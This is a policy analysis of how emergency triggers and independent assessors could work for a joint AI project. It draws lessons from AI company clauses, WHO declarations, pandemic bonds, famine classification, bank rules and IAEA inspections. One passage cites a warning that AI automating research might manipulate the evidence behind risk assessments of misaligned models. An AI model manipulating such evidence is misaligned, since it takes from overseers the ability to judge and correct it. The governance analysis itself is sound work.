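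The finding does not stop any work by itself. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond at this threshold with ambitious security research, logging and AI analysis of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. The policy also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that even states could not use its models, or stolen copies of them, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone. Its two promises to delay would apply only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, could make a strong safety argument.

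A stricter rule on outside review applies when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company must then see the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic did not conclude this about Mythos 5.2. It is unclear from the text whether a finding based on future models is enough to trigger the rule.

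Assessors will also have to decide how far to trust AI in their own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI automates research, it may produce much of the analysis behind such assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. A joint project that used its own models to analyse a rival would need some way to check those models.

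### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves plenty of room for argument. According to OpenAI's published account of its structure, its own board would decide when AGI had been achieved. Microsoft had therefore invested in a partner that could end part of their agreement by making a finding in its own favour. A party to an emergency-powers agreement would face a similar risk if the other party could declare the emergency.

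OpenAI and Microsoft later defined AGI by profit in an undisclosed 2023 agreement, according to a report by The Information that Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, or about $100 billion. This was easier to measure than the charter's definition, though someone would still have had to judge how much the systems could earn. It was a poor measure of capability, because a very powerful model that OpenAI kept for its own staff might earn nothing, while a less capable but popular one could earn a fortune. The threshold did protect Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay it back in full.

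In October 2025 the companies added an outside check. OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made, so the company could no longer decide alone, as TechRadar observed. This is the design in which two bodies must agree. But nothing in the announcement would have let the panel act first if OpenAI had kept quiet about a breakthrough.

The companies also reduced how much depended on the panel. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032, even for models developed after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights would still end with AGI.

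The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would become non-exclusive and run until 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this to mean the AGI clause was dead. Willison's history of the clause includes no declaration of AGI under any version, so the panel apparently never had a declaration to verify.

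Two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake tried relying on a board's judgment, a numerical threshold and an expert panel before settling on dates. Nobody has to assess whether a date has arrived, and neither side can argue that it came early. The original Intelsat similarly lowered its required majority after 60 days. A joint project could use dates for some purposes, such as letting a veto delay deployment for up to three months. But dates don't reflect how quickly a rival is moving, so they can't replace a finding that an emergency exists.

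### Classified benchmarks in the United States

Governments can also keep the trigger secret. A 2026 US executive order set up classified benchmarks to decide which AI models are "covered". Critics object that releases are being held back based on unpublished criteria.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping test questions secret, as CAISI does with PortBench. Developers can train on a published hacking test, and attackers can learn from it what the government considers dangerous.

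A government could keep every test question classified and still publish the fields it tests, the score at which a model becomes covered, the margin of error and the time it has to decide. A developer could then estimate from its own tests whether a new model was likely to be covered, and dispute a surprising result. Without that information, it can't plan around even a fixed threshold. In Louis Kaplow's terms, officials have done the work of writing a rule in advance, but the people it affects lose the main benefit of a rule, which is knowing beforehand what it requires.

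Classified criteria would cause more trouble in a joint project. If only A's officials knew the score that suspended the vetoes, B could not tell a fixed trigger from a declaration by A. B would at least need its own people cleared to see the criteria, and a copy sealed on the day of signing to check that A had not changed them later.

### Independence, access and consequences

| Arrangement | Who makes the finding | What outsiders can check | What follows |
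|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rival clause | OpenAI's leadership | The rival's model, if its weights are public, and OpenAI's announcement | OpenAI may weaken its safeguards |
| Anthropic's promises to delay | Anthropic | Its published comparison with competitors, when it relies on one | Delay, if the evidence about rivals is strong enough |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Anthropic, with METR assessing separately | METR's conclusions, without most of the key evidence | More security, monitoring and review |
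| Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause, October 2025 version | OpenAI, then an expert panel | The announced terms | Microsoft loses exclusivity and some research rights |
| Classified US benchmarks | The US government | Not the criteria | The model is covered, and critics say releases are delayed |

No outside body has had both access to a company's internal data and the authority to decide whether a trigger has been met. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data but had no authority to decide whether the company had met its threshold. The AGI panel could have blocked a finding but never had a case. The FRONTIER Act would not give an outside body both powers either, because the Secretary of Commerce would make the findings.

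Triggers seem to get an independent assessor when someone other than the company declaring them stands to lose. Microsoft had rights at stake and a contract to negotiate, and it ended up with a panel to review OpenAI's judgment. Nobody held comparable rights under the two companies' safety policies, which the companies could rewrite themselves. B is in Microsoft's position, and its best chance to insist on an independent assessor is before it contributes its chips and researchers.

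These arrangements also offer little guidance on certifying a breakout by a rival that won't cooperate. Only the clauses about competitors require a finding about somebody else's AI, and the companies make that finding themselves. METR had a cooperative company, internal data and people to explain the data, yet its benchmark estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR also took eleven weeks, almost as long as the three months of safety tests that A wants to cut short.

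## What triggers and declarations have done in epidemics, famines and bank failures

AI companies and governments have barely used the triggers they have written, so most of the evidence about how such rules work comes from other fields. Epidemics come closest to a fair test, because from 2017 to 2020 a fixed trigger and a declaration by judgment covered the same outbreaks. Famine experts combine numerical thresholds with a review committee, and American bank regulators use fixed ratios with an exception that senior officials can vote to invoke.

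### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

Donors were slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, so the World Bank looked for money that would arrive automatically. In 2017 it sold bonds that paid interest, but if an epidemic met certain conditions, some or all of the buyers' capital would go to poor countries instead of being repaid. The World Bank (2017) announced that the trigger would depend on deaths, speed of spread and whether the disease had crossed a border, all measured from public World Health Organization (WHO) data.

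The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told an audience that year that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) contrasts this with the 386-page prospectus, which did not provide for payment at the first sign of an epidemic. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold:

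- at least 250 cases, with laboratories confirming more than 20% of the total
- at least 250 deaths in the Bank's client countries
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- exponential growth in cases in the client countries, as calculated by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide.

Each condition is reasonable by itself, but each one added makes the trigger more likely to miss an emergency. If a real emergency had a 90% chance of meeting each of five conditions in time, and the conditions were independent, it would have only a 59% chance of meeting all five (0.9^5). Real conditions tend to move together, so the true figure would be higher, but a joint project that kept adding safeguards to its trigger would have the same problem.

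#### Why Congo's Ebola outbreak did not pay

The Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 killed 2,287 people before it ended in June 2020. The bonds required more than 250 confirmed Ebola deaths, and in late 2018 Artemis, a news service for this kind of insurance, reported that the toll had reached 296. The bonds still paid nothing, because the disease also had to spread to another country. According to the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, 20 people had to die in a neighbouring country. Uganda recorded only a few deaths, though some deaths there may have gone uncounted.

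Michael Bennett, who ran the World Bank's structured finance team, told the journalist Strohecker that the bonds were meant for events that crossed borders. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, agree that critics should have targeted this definition of the event, not the trigger's details. They also warn designers against preparing for the most recent disaster. The bonds suited an outbreak like the one in 2014, which spread through three countries, but the next large outbreak stayed almost entirely in one. A clause written after a breakout that used an enormous training run could fail in the same way if the next rival broke out by using a better method instead.

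A smaller fund beside the bonds did help Congo. Its steering body could approve money for outbreaks that didn't meet the bonds' strict conditions, and it approved up to $20 million within three days of a request, according to an announcement on ReliefWeb. In all, the fund paid $61.4 million for two Congolese outbreaks. Madhav and colleagues count this "cash window" among the scheme's successes. The steering body's discretion made up for the fixed trigger's failure to release money, much like the design in which either a trigger or a declaration is enough.

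#### What happened with Covid-19

China told WHO about the new disease on 31 December 2019. Cases and deaths soon passed the bonds' thresholds by a wide margin, and the 12-week wait ended on 23 March 2020, as another Artemis report explains. The growth condition was the last to be met. AIR Worldwide calculated growth for each week from that week's data and the next week's, and the condition first held for the week starting 31 March. The firm's report came out in mid-April, about 108 days after China's notice, whereas WHO had declared an emergency 30 days after the notice.

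On 27 April the World Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. This was the most the bonds and related insurance contracts could pay for a coronavirus, and it consisted of all $150 million of one class and a sixth of the $275 million in the other. All the money had arrived by 30 September. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

The Bank argues that the money came early for the world's poorest countries, which had only 0.62% of reported cases when the conditions were met. This argument has some merit, but the sum was also small, and waiting in an epidemic is expensive. The Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that.

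Other automatic schemes are much faster. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay, because instruments had measured the magnitude during the quake. A fixed trigger cannot take effect until all its measurements are in, so a joint project's capability trigger would have to wait for test scores.

The conditions were so strict partly because the bonds had to attract investors. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes Olga Jonas of the Harvard Global Health Institute, who wrote that attracting investors meant "designing them to reduce the probability of payout". Like the investors, B loses something when the trigger fires, so it would ask for one more condition before signing. Outsiders also could not quickly check the result of the growth condition, because the method and data were hard to obtain. The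 Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

However, a rival might read the contract and change its behavior in response, which a virus cannot do. The bonds also relied on death counts that governments reported to WHO and that aid workers could question. A secretive rival would publish no comparable data.

### WHO's emergency declarations

For most of the past two decades, WHO's highest level of alert has been the "public health emergency of international concern". This is defined as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response, with no numerical threshold. The Director-General decides whether to declare one, normally after hearing from an emergency committee of outside experts. A declaration lets WHO issue recommendations, which governments may ignore.

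#### Ebola in 2014

WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Guinea had Ebola. On 4 June a scientist in its Africa office told headquarters that senior staff there had proposed declaring an emergency. Six days later, a memo to the Director-General, Margaret Chan, warned that a declaration, or even a committee meeting, "could be seen as a hostile act". *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*, an Associated Press investigation carried by CBS News, found that officials also worried about the economies of the affected countries and the pilgrimage to Mecca. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the first announcement, when nearly 1,000 people had died.

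A WHO spokeswoman said that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misread the documents, according to CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*. That is hard to reconcile with the memo. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), made up of outside experts whom WHO appointed, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" and wrote that independent and courageous decision-making was absent in the early months.

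The officials' fears had some basis. Nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO hadn't recommended, and these hurt the affected countries. Sylvie Briand, who headed WHO's epidemic diseases department, compared a declaration to signing a "death warrant" for a developing country. WHO had also been accused of alarmism after declaring an emergency over swine flu in 2009. Officials who expect a finding to set off a harmful response have a reason to delay the finding. A project would ease that pressure if it let its assessor establish the facts without immediately suspending B's veto.

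Chan also had milder options than declaring an emergency. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) points out that she had convened the committee nine times over MERS, a coronavirus disease, without declaring an emergency, and that those meetings kept governments alert. She did not convene a committee on Ebola until August. The Ebola panel suggested an intermediate level of alarm, also to keep governments alert.

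The case also shows how withheld information can hamper whoever must decide whether to declare an emergency. Guinea's health ministry passed on only confirmed cases and deaths, which one WHO expert thought was meant to reassure foreigners in the mining industry. But staff from WHO and Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, were in the country and could see patients whom the official figures left out. Outside observers would not have similar access to a rival AI developer's data centres, except through spying.

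#### Two divided committees

WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. China had then confirmed 557 cases. When the committee met again on 30 January and supported a declaration, China had confirmed 7,711. An independent panel later concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting, but also that many governments wasted February after the declaration. The week's delay therefore probably did less harm than the jump in cases suggests.

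Tedros faced a similar split over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, but decided differently. On 21 July 2022, nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. He declared one two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing. A rule requiring both the official and the committee to agree would have blocked the declaration.

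Many people in rich countries got vaccines after that declaration, but Congo, the centre of the disease, did not. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, though by then a new variant was emerging in Congo. Officials who are free to act on weak signals can still fail to notice them. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure, Not A Starting Point'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports researcher Els Torreele's conclusion that there were many warnings but "nobody was really listening until August 2024", when WHO declared a second emergency. Helen Clark, who co-chairs the panel that published Torreele's study, said that a declaration means the world is already too late for many people.

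#### A new level, and an early declaration

WHO's members amended the rules in June 2024, adding a "pandemic emergency" above the existing alarm, whereas the Ebola panel had wanted a level below it. The changes took effect in September 2025. The new level is for a communicable disease that has spread widely across several countries, exceeds what health systems can handle, causes substantial social or economic disruption and needs rapid, coordinated action by whole governments. The Director-General still judges whether a disease meets this test, and a high risk of the spread, overload and disruption is enough.

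In May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a kind of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment, before the committee had met, which WHO (2026) called a first. The rules allowed it, and he had consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Congo's Ituri Province. Uganda had reported two confirmed cases in the previous two days, one of them fatal. The numbers were uncertain, but eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested the outbreak was much larger than recorded. The pandemic bonds, had they still existed, would have been far from paying out.

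The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with it (WHO, *Temporary recommendations*, 2026). This resembles a provisional opening, except that an official's judgment began the process instead of a fixed trigger. The case also shows that expert review can follow within days when the experts are ready and the affected governments share what they know.

The quick declaration did not contain the disease. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 11,613 confirmed cases in Congo by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths, and named insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. These figures don't show how much worse the outbreak would have been if the declaration had come later. But they do suggest that a joint project that suspends its vetoes on time also needs useful measures to take afterwards.

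WHO's experience is a weak guide to how a judge would treat B's veto. Tedros had two cooperative governments to consult, and his declaration took no legal rights from either.

### Famine classification

A famine classification joins numbers to a panel. The system used by the United Nations, aid agencies and many governments is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which puts areas into five phases. An area is in famine, within the fifth phase, when it passes three thresholds:

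- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

These thresholds are very high. In a camp of 500,000 people, the third means 100 deaths a day, or 9,000 in three months. The IPC's lower phases give earlier warnings, and analysts can project a famine before it starts, but they classify one as under way only when people are already dying in large numbers.

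Analysts in the country usually do the first assessment. When they find a famine, or can't agree whether there is one, a Famine Review Committee of independent experts examines the evidence. When data are missing, analysts may still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence for two of the three thresholds and can reasonably infer from other evidence that the area has probably passed the third.

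#### Sudan, where a government withdrew

Fighting kept most researchers out of Zamzam, a camp in Darfur housing about half a million displaced people. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated in February 2024 that a child was dying there every two hours. The review committee concluded on 1 August, almost six months later, that famine was under way. It had to rely heavily on the charity's surveys and on indirect evidence about food supplies.

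Sudan's government denied that there was a famine. In December 2024, just before the committee published findings of famine in five areas, the government suspended its participation in the IPC and accused it of producing unreliable reports. The committee did not need the government's consent to publish, but it did need data, and the fighting left too little of it to classify some other areas.

#### Gaza, where the measurement was in dispute

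On 22 August 2025 the IPC classified famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. More than half a million people in the Gaza Strip faced catastrophic hunger. The survey teams could not weigh and measure enough children for the usual malnutrition test, so they measured upper-arm circumference instead. The IPC's famine threshold on that measure is 15% of children malnourished, compared with 30% on the usual test. Records of deaths were incomplete, and the committee inferred that the real death rate had probably passed the threshold.

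Israel, which controlled the entry of food, rejected the finding and accused the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold so that it could find a famine. The IPC replied that the arm measurement and its 15% threshold were already part of its rules. This is a persuasive answer to the charge that the IPC changed its standard for Gaza, and the IPC could give it only because it had put the substitute measure in writing beforehand. The answer doesn't remove the uncertainty about deaths. North Gaza Governorate may have been worse off, but the IPC had too little evidence to classify it.

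A joint project could borrow the idea of a written substitute. Its clause might specify which evidence would replace a capability test if a rival refused access, such as chips in operation together with reliable testimony from an engineer, and how much less confidence that evidence would justify. B could examine the substitutes before joining.

The committee's willingness to reject famine claims is also worth copying. In June 2024 it reviewed an American-funded analysis that suggested famine in northern Gaza and found that the evidence did not support that conclusion. B would find a panel more credible if it had rejected alarms before.

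Hunger on this scale is hard to hide. Doctors see it, families describe it, food prices rise, and most of the people affected want outsiders to know. In a secret AI project, the people with the best evidence work for the rival and may face prison for sharing it. With so little data, outsiders could seldom establish two of three thresholds clearly enough to infer whether the third had been met.

### Bank capital ratios and the systemic-risk exception

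American regulators let many failing savings banks stay open in the 1980s, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress took away part of the regulators' discretion. Under the system it created, called prompt corrective action, a bank's capital ratios determine what its regulator must do. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left after the bank paid its debts.

One of the ratios compares a bank's core capital with its total assets. Under the ordinary rules, a bank at 5% or more can count as well capitalised. Below 4% it is undercapitalised and has to limit its growth and submit a plan to raise capital. Below 3% the regulator must impose tougher measures. If tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of assets or less, the regulator has 90 days to close the bank or put it under official control. The regulator can take a different action only if it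 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agree that the alternative would work better.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed this system in 2011, after the financial crisis. It found that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that came under the capital rules and then failed cost the fund money. Other signs of trouble, such as poor management or risky lending, had usually appeared well before capital ratios fell, and the auditors suggested adding earlier triggers.

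The delay comes from how banks value their assets. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 92 and capital of 8, so its capital ratio is 8%. Its bonds then lose 6 in market value. If the rules let the bank record them at their original price, it still reports a ratio of 8%. At market prices the ratio would be (94 − 92) / 94, or about 2.1%, just above the level at which the regulator must prepare to close the bank.

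Silicon Valley Bank was in roughly this position at the end of 2022. It had about $16 billion of capital and about $15 billion of unrecognised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, but its ratios still qualified it as well capitalised. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. By the next morning they had asked for about $100 billion more, and regulators closed the bank without the 90-day rule ever applying.

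Supervisors' judgment had not worked much better. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified many weaknesses at the bank, including 31 open supervisory findings, but had been too slow to force it to fix them. The bank had even published the losses in the notes to its accounts. A compute threshold could give a joint project the same false reassurance as the ratio.

#### A vote over one weekend

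The 1991 law also requires the FDIC to resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so depositors with more than the insured limit of $250,000 often take losses. Officials can waive this requirement if they find that following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary must then approve it after consulting the President.

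The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve voted unanimously to recommend a systemic risk exception, and the Treasury Secretary approved it by Sunday 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed. The exception protected every depositor there and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed that Sunday, but it did not protect shareholders. The FDIC later estimated that covering the uninsured deposits cost about $16 billion, which it charged to other banks, mostly large ones.

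This is the closest of these arrangements to an emergency clause, because it suspends a rule that normally binds the people who invoke it. It shows that more than one body can reach a supermajority quickly. A joint project could likewise require two thirds of an expert panel and two thirds of a council on which B has seats. But the officials in Washington already worked together and had the banks' records, and a run on deposits can be seen hour by hour. They also belonged to one government, and none had joined on the promise of not being outvoted.

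It is harder to say whether the exception was necessary. Investors and technology companies with money in the bank spent the weekend calling for a rescue and benefited from it. If officials had refused, other banks might have failed within days, or the panic might have faded. When an emergency measure succeeds, nobody can see what would have happened without it, so nobody can check whether the alarm was justified. The same would be true if a joint project overrode B and the rival's breakout then came to nothing.

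### Speed, errors and political pressure

| Arrangement | Speed | Known or disputed errors | Where the pressure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic bonds | About 108 days for Covid-19 | No payment for Ebola in Congo | Investors and donors, while setting the conditions |
| WHO declarations | 30 days for Covid-19, 138 for Ebola in 2014 | Late in 2014 | Affected governments, and fear of trade and travel bans |
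| Famine classification | Almost six months after the first alarm in Zamzam | No finding where data were too thin | Governments that denied the famine |
| Bank capital ratios | Often after the losses had built up | Silicon Valley Bank passed until it failed | Banks' interest in not recognising losses |
| Systemic-risk exception | Two days in 2023 | Need for the rescue still disputed | Depositors and investors who wanted a rescue |

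Declarations were not reliably faster than the fixed trigger. For Covid-19, WHO declared an emergency 11 weeks before the World Bank's pandemic bonds met their trigger. For Ebola in Congo, it declared one only in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began, after its committee had three times declined to recommend doing so. The bonds never paid out for that outbreak. Speed seems to have depended more on whether somebody could measure the danger quickly and whether anyone powerful wanted to delay.

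Most of the errors in the table are missed or late emergencies. This may be partly because disasters lead to inquiries, while unnecessary alarms are often forgotten. But WHO's experience after swine flu suggests that false alarms matter too, because criticism of one can make officials slower to act the next time.

In a joint project, A would probably push for an early emergency finding. Guinea, Sudan and Israel, by contrast, all had reasons to resist one, and WHO's leaders expected trouble if they made one. The weekend rescue of 2023 is the only case in which powerful people pushed officials to use their emergency authority. Officials acted fastest in that case, and outsiders still can't tell whether they were right.

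## How an independent assessment body could be built

An assessor for a joint project would know far more about the project than about its rivals. It would have the right to inspect members, because they agree to this when they join. It could learn about a rival only through members' intelligence, remote sensing such as satellite images, or whatever the rival consents to show. If the charter's drafters overlook this limit, they will require the assessor to certify things it can't know.

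### What each source lets an assessor certify

Inspecting the members is useful partly because a trigger that compares the rival with the project depends on the project's figures as much as on the rival's. In the five-member example, the assessor could certify how much compute the project has, how well its new model scores, and which of the remaining safety tests matter most. It could also check whether A's planned response is as easy to reverse as A claims.

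The assessor can certify that A's intelligence report exists, that A has summarised it fairly and how many independent sources support it. It is harder to establish whether the report is true, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has sometimes managed it. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly said that a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran was a secret nuclear store. Acting on this tip, IAEA inspectors took samples there the following February and found particles of processed uranium, which gave the agency its own evidence.

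The agency has also shown that a member's evidence was false. In early 2003 the United States gave it documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The agency compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, and on 7 March its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The check took about a month and did not require a visit to Niger. An assessor with no access to the rival might likewise be able to discredit A's report, even if it could never confirm it.

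Remote sensing supports narrower findings. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency has since monitored the country's reactors by satellite. It reports steam, vehicles and new buildings, but cautions that it can't confirm what the facilities are doing without access. An assessor could similarly describe visible activity at a 380 MW data centre, but couldn't confirm what the centre was doing without access.

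The assessment body can learn the most when the rival consents to assessment, but the rival can withdraw that consent. A company that sells in the members' markets might have little choice but to cooperate. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the European Commission would gain powers on 2 August 2026 to demand access to frontier models. A state programme, however, could refuse. An international oversight body like the one governments proposed in September 2026 would help if rivals joined it, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the US opposes international regulation.

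### Inspectors who report and a board that votes

The IAEA separates finding facts from deciding what they mean. Inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to a 35-country Board of Governors. The board decides whether a state has broken its obligations and whether to refer the matter to the Security Council.

On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. On 12 June the board voted 19 to 3 that Iran was in breach of its obligations. Eleven countries abstained and two didn't vote. It was the first such finding against Iran in almost 20 years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and in early July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

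The result depended on the counting rule. The 19 countries in favor were 86% of those that voted for or against, but only 54% of the board. If the rule had required two thirds of all members, the resolution would have needed 24 votes and failed. A joint project should therefore settle in advance whether an abstention counts as a refusal.

Leaving the decision to the board didn't protect the inspectors from blame. Iranian officials accused Grossi of preparing the way for the attack, although he said within days that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Governments can use a finding to justify more than it establishes, so an assessor should state what it hasn't found as plainly as what it has. For example, if it certifies the size of a rival's training run, it should add that it doesn't know what the model can do.

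### Government examiners or private auditors

Many plans for AI oversight rely on outside assessors without explaining where they would come from. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, reviews OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law provision by provision. The blueprint explains how federal law would displace state law in far more detail than it describes the assessors, the methods of measurement or the thresholds. Khan calls only the accountability provision "least-developed", but the weakness on assessors is also serious, because the blueprint's audits need qualified private auditors and very few exist.

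Six companies have promised to hire such auditors anyway. The accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026 calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a committee meeting by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, who reports to its own board. If A had an auditor on these terms, B would have no right to see the results.

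Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill with the 45-day emergency orders, the Under Secretary for AI Security could license a private verification organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its assessment plan is adequate. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to engage a licensed verifier. The verifier could ask for unredacted records, systems and interviews, and would have to disclose any material limit on its access. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Government Accountability Office would study the market every year, including how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

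Under the bill, the developer would still choose its verifier. ARI wants the government to do all the examinations at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. In a second phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine each field of risk. In the third, two verifiers would examine each field, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. A field would move to the next phase only once officials certified that it had enough accredited verifiers. The government would always keep a share of the examinations so that its staff kept the skill.

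ARI accepts that the government may eventually have too many examinations to handle. Examining five developers twice a year in each of ARI's five fields would already require 50 examinations. But a joint project has only one developer to inspect and perhaps three or four rivals to watch. Khan argues that even with about five leading companies, government assessors could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a new private industry. That argument is stronger for a joint project, which should have a small permanent public body, with specialists hired when needed.

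ARI also divides the work in a way that suits an emergency clause. The government may delegate the technical task of checking whether a developer follows its published safety plan, but it never delegates judging whether the plan is good enough, because that affects policy. In the example, the assessor would say whether the rival's run is on course to pass 10^27 FLOP, and the members would decide whether that is an emergency.

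### Appointment, removal and money

The EU has already built a standing panel of AI experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission appoints up to 60 people for renewable two-year terms after a public call. Each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area gets between one and three places if suitable candidates apply. Experts can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. The Commission can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules, and it keeps a reserve list of replacements.

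An expert who wants a second term depends on the institution that the panel advises. If A controlled reappointments in the joint project, an assessor might hesitate before dismissing A's report. A single term of six years would remove that pressure. The members could also choose assessors by elimination, so that no assessor would be A's or B's delegate. If they drew up a list of 20 candidates and each of the five members struck off up to two, at least ten would remain, enough to fill seven seats.

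Members also need to vet assessors only once, when they are appointed, and give up the power to reject them later, even when an assessor asks to read embarrassing files. IAEA rules let a state refuse individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there.

Drafters of removal rules could start from the FRONTIER Act's grounds for revoking a verifier's licence, which include a misleading assessment plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, and methods that technology has made obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences.

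That last ground encourages verifiers to raise alarms, because a verifier can lose its licence for missing a danger but no ground is aimed at needless alarms. This may suit a regulator, since a false alarm delays the developer and costs it some money. In the joint project, the same incentive would push the assessor towards certifying A's report. The members should judge an assessor by whether it followed its published methods, whatever it found.

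Members can also influence the body through its funding. ARI would send developers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs, and cap the share of a verifier's income that can come from one developer. The joint project has only five payers, so a cap would help less than a reserve. If the body costs $100 million a year and A pays half, a reserve of one year's budget would cover A's share for two years after A stopped paying.

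Finding people may be harder. The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan. Khan notes that a credible evaluator has to hire from the leading AI companies, which pay more than governments and may later hire those people back. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict such moves. A joint body would also need people who can read satellite images, trace chip sales and question intelligence analysts. Some of them would probably come on loan from A. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to take instructions from outside the agency. Borrowed staff should accept the same rule and work on files from members other than their own.

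### Reading A's secret file

A has refused to show its evidence to C because that would expose a source. If A trusts the assessor more than it trusts C, it can show the evidence to the assessor instead. The FRONTIER Act's rules for a separate yearly audit are a useful model. They let a developer limit auditors' notes and copies and require them to read sensitive papers on its premises. A could impose the same terms on three assessors.

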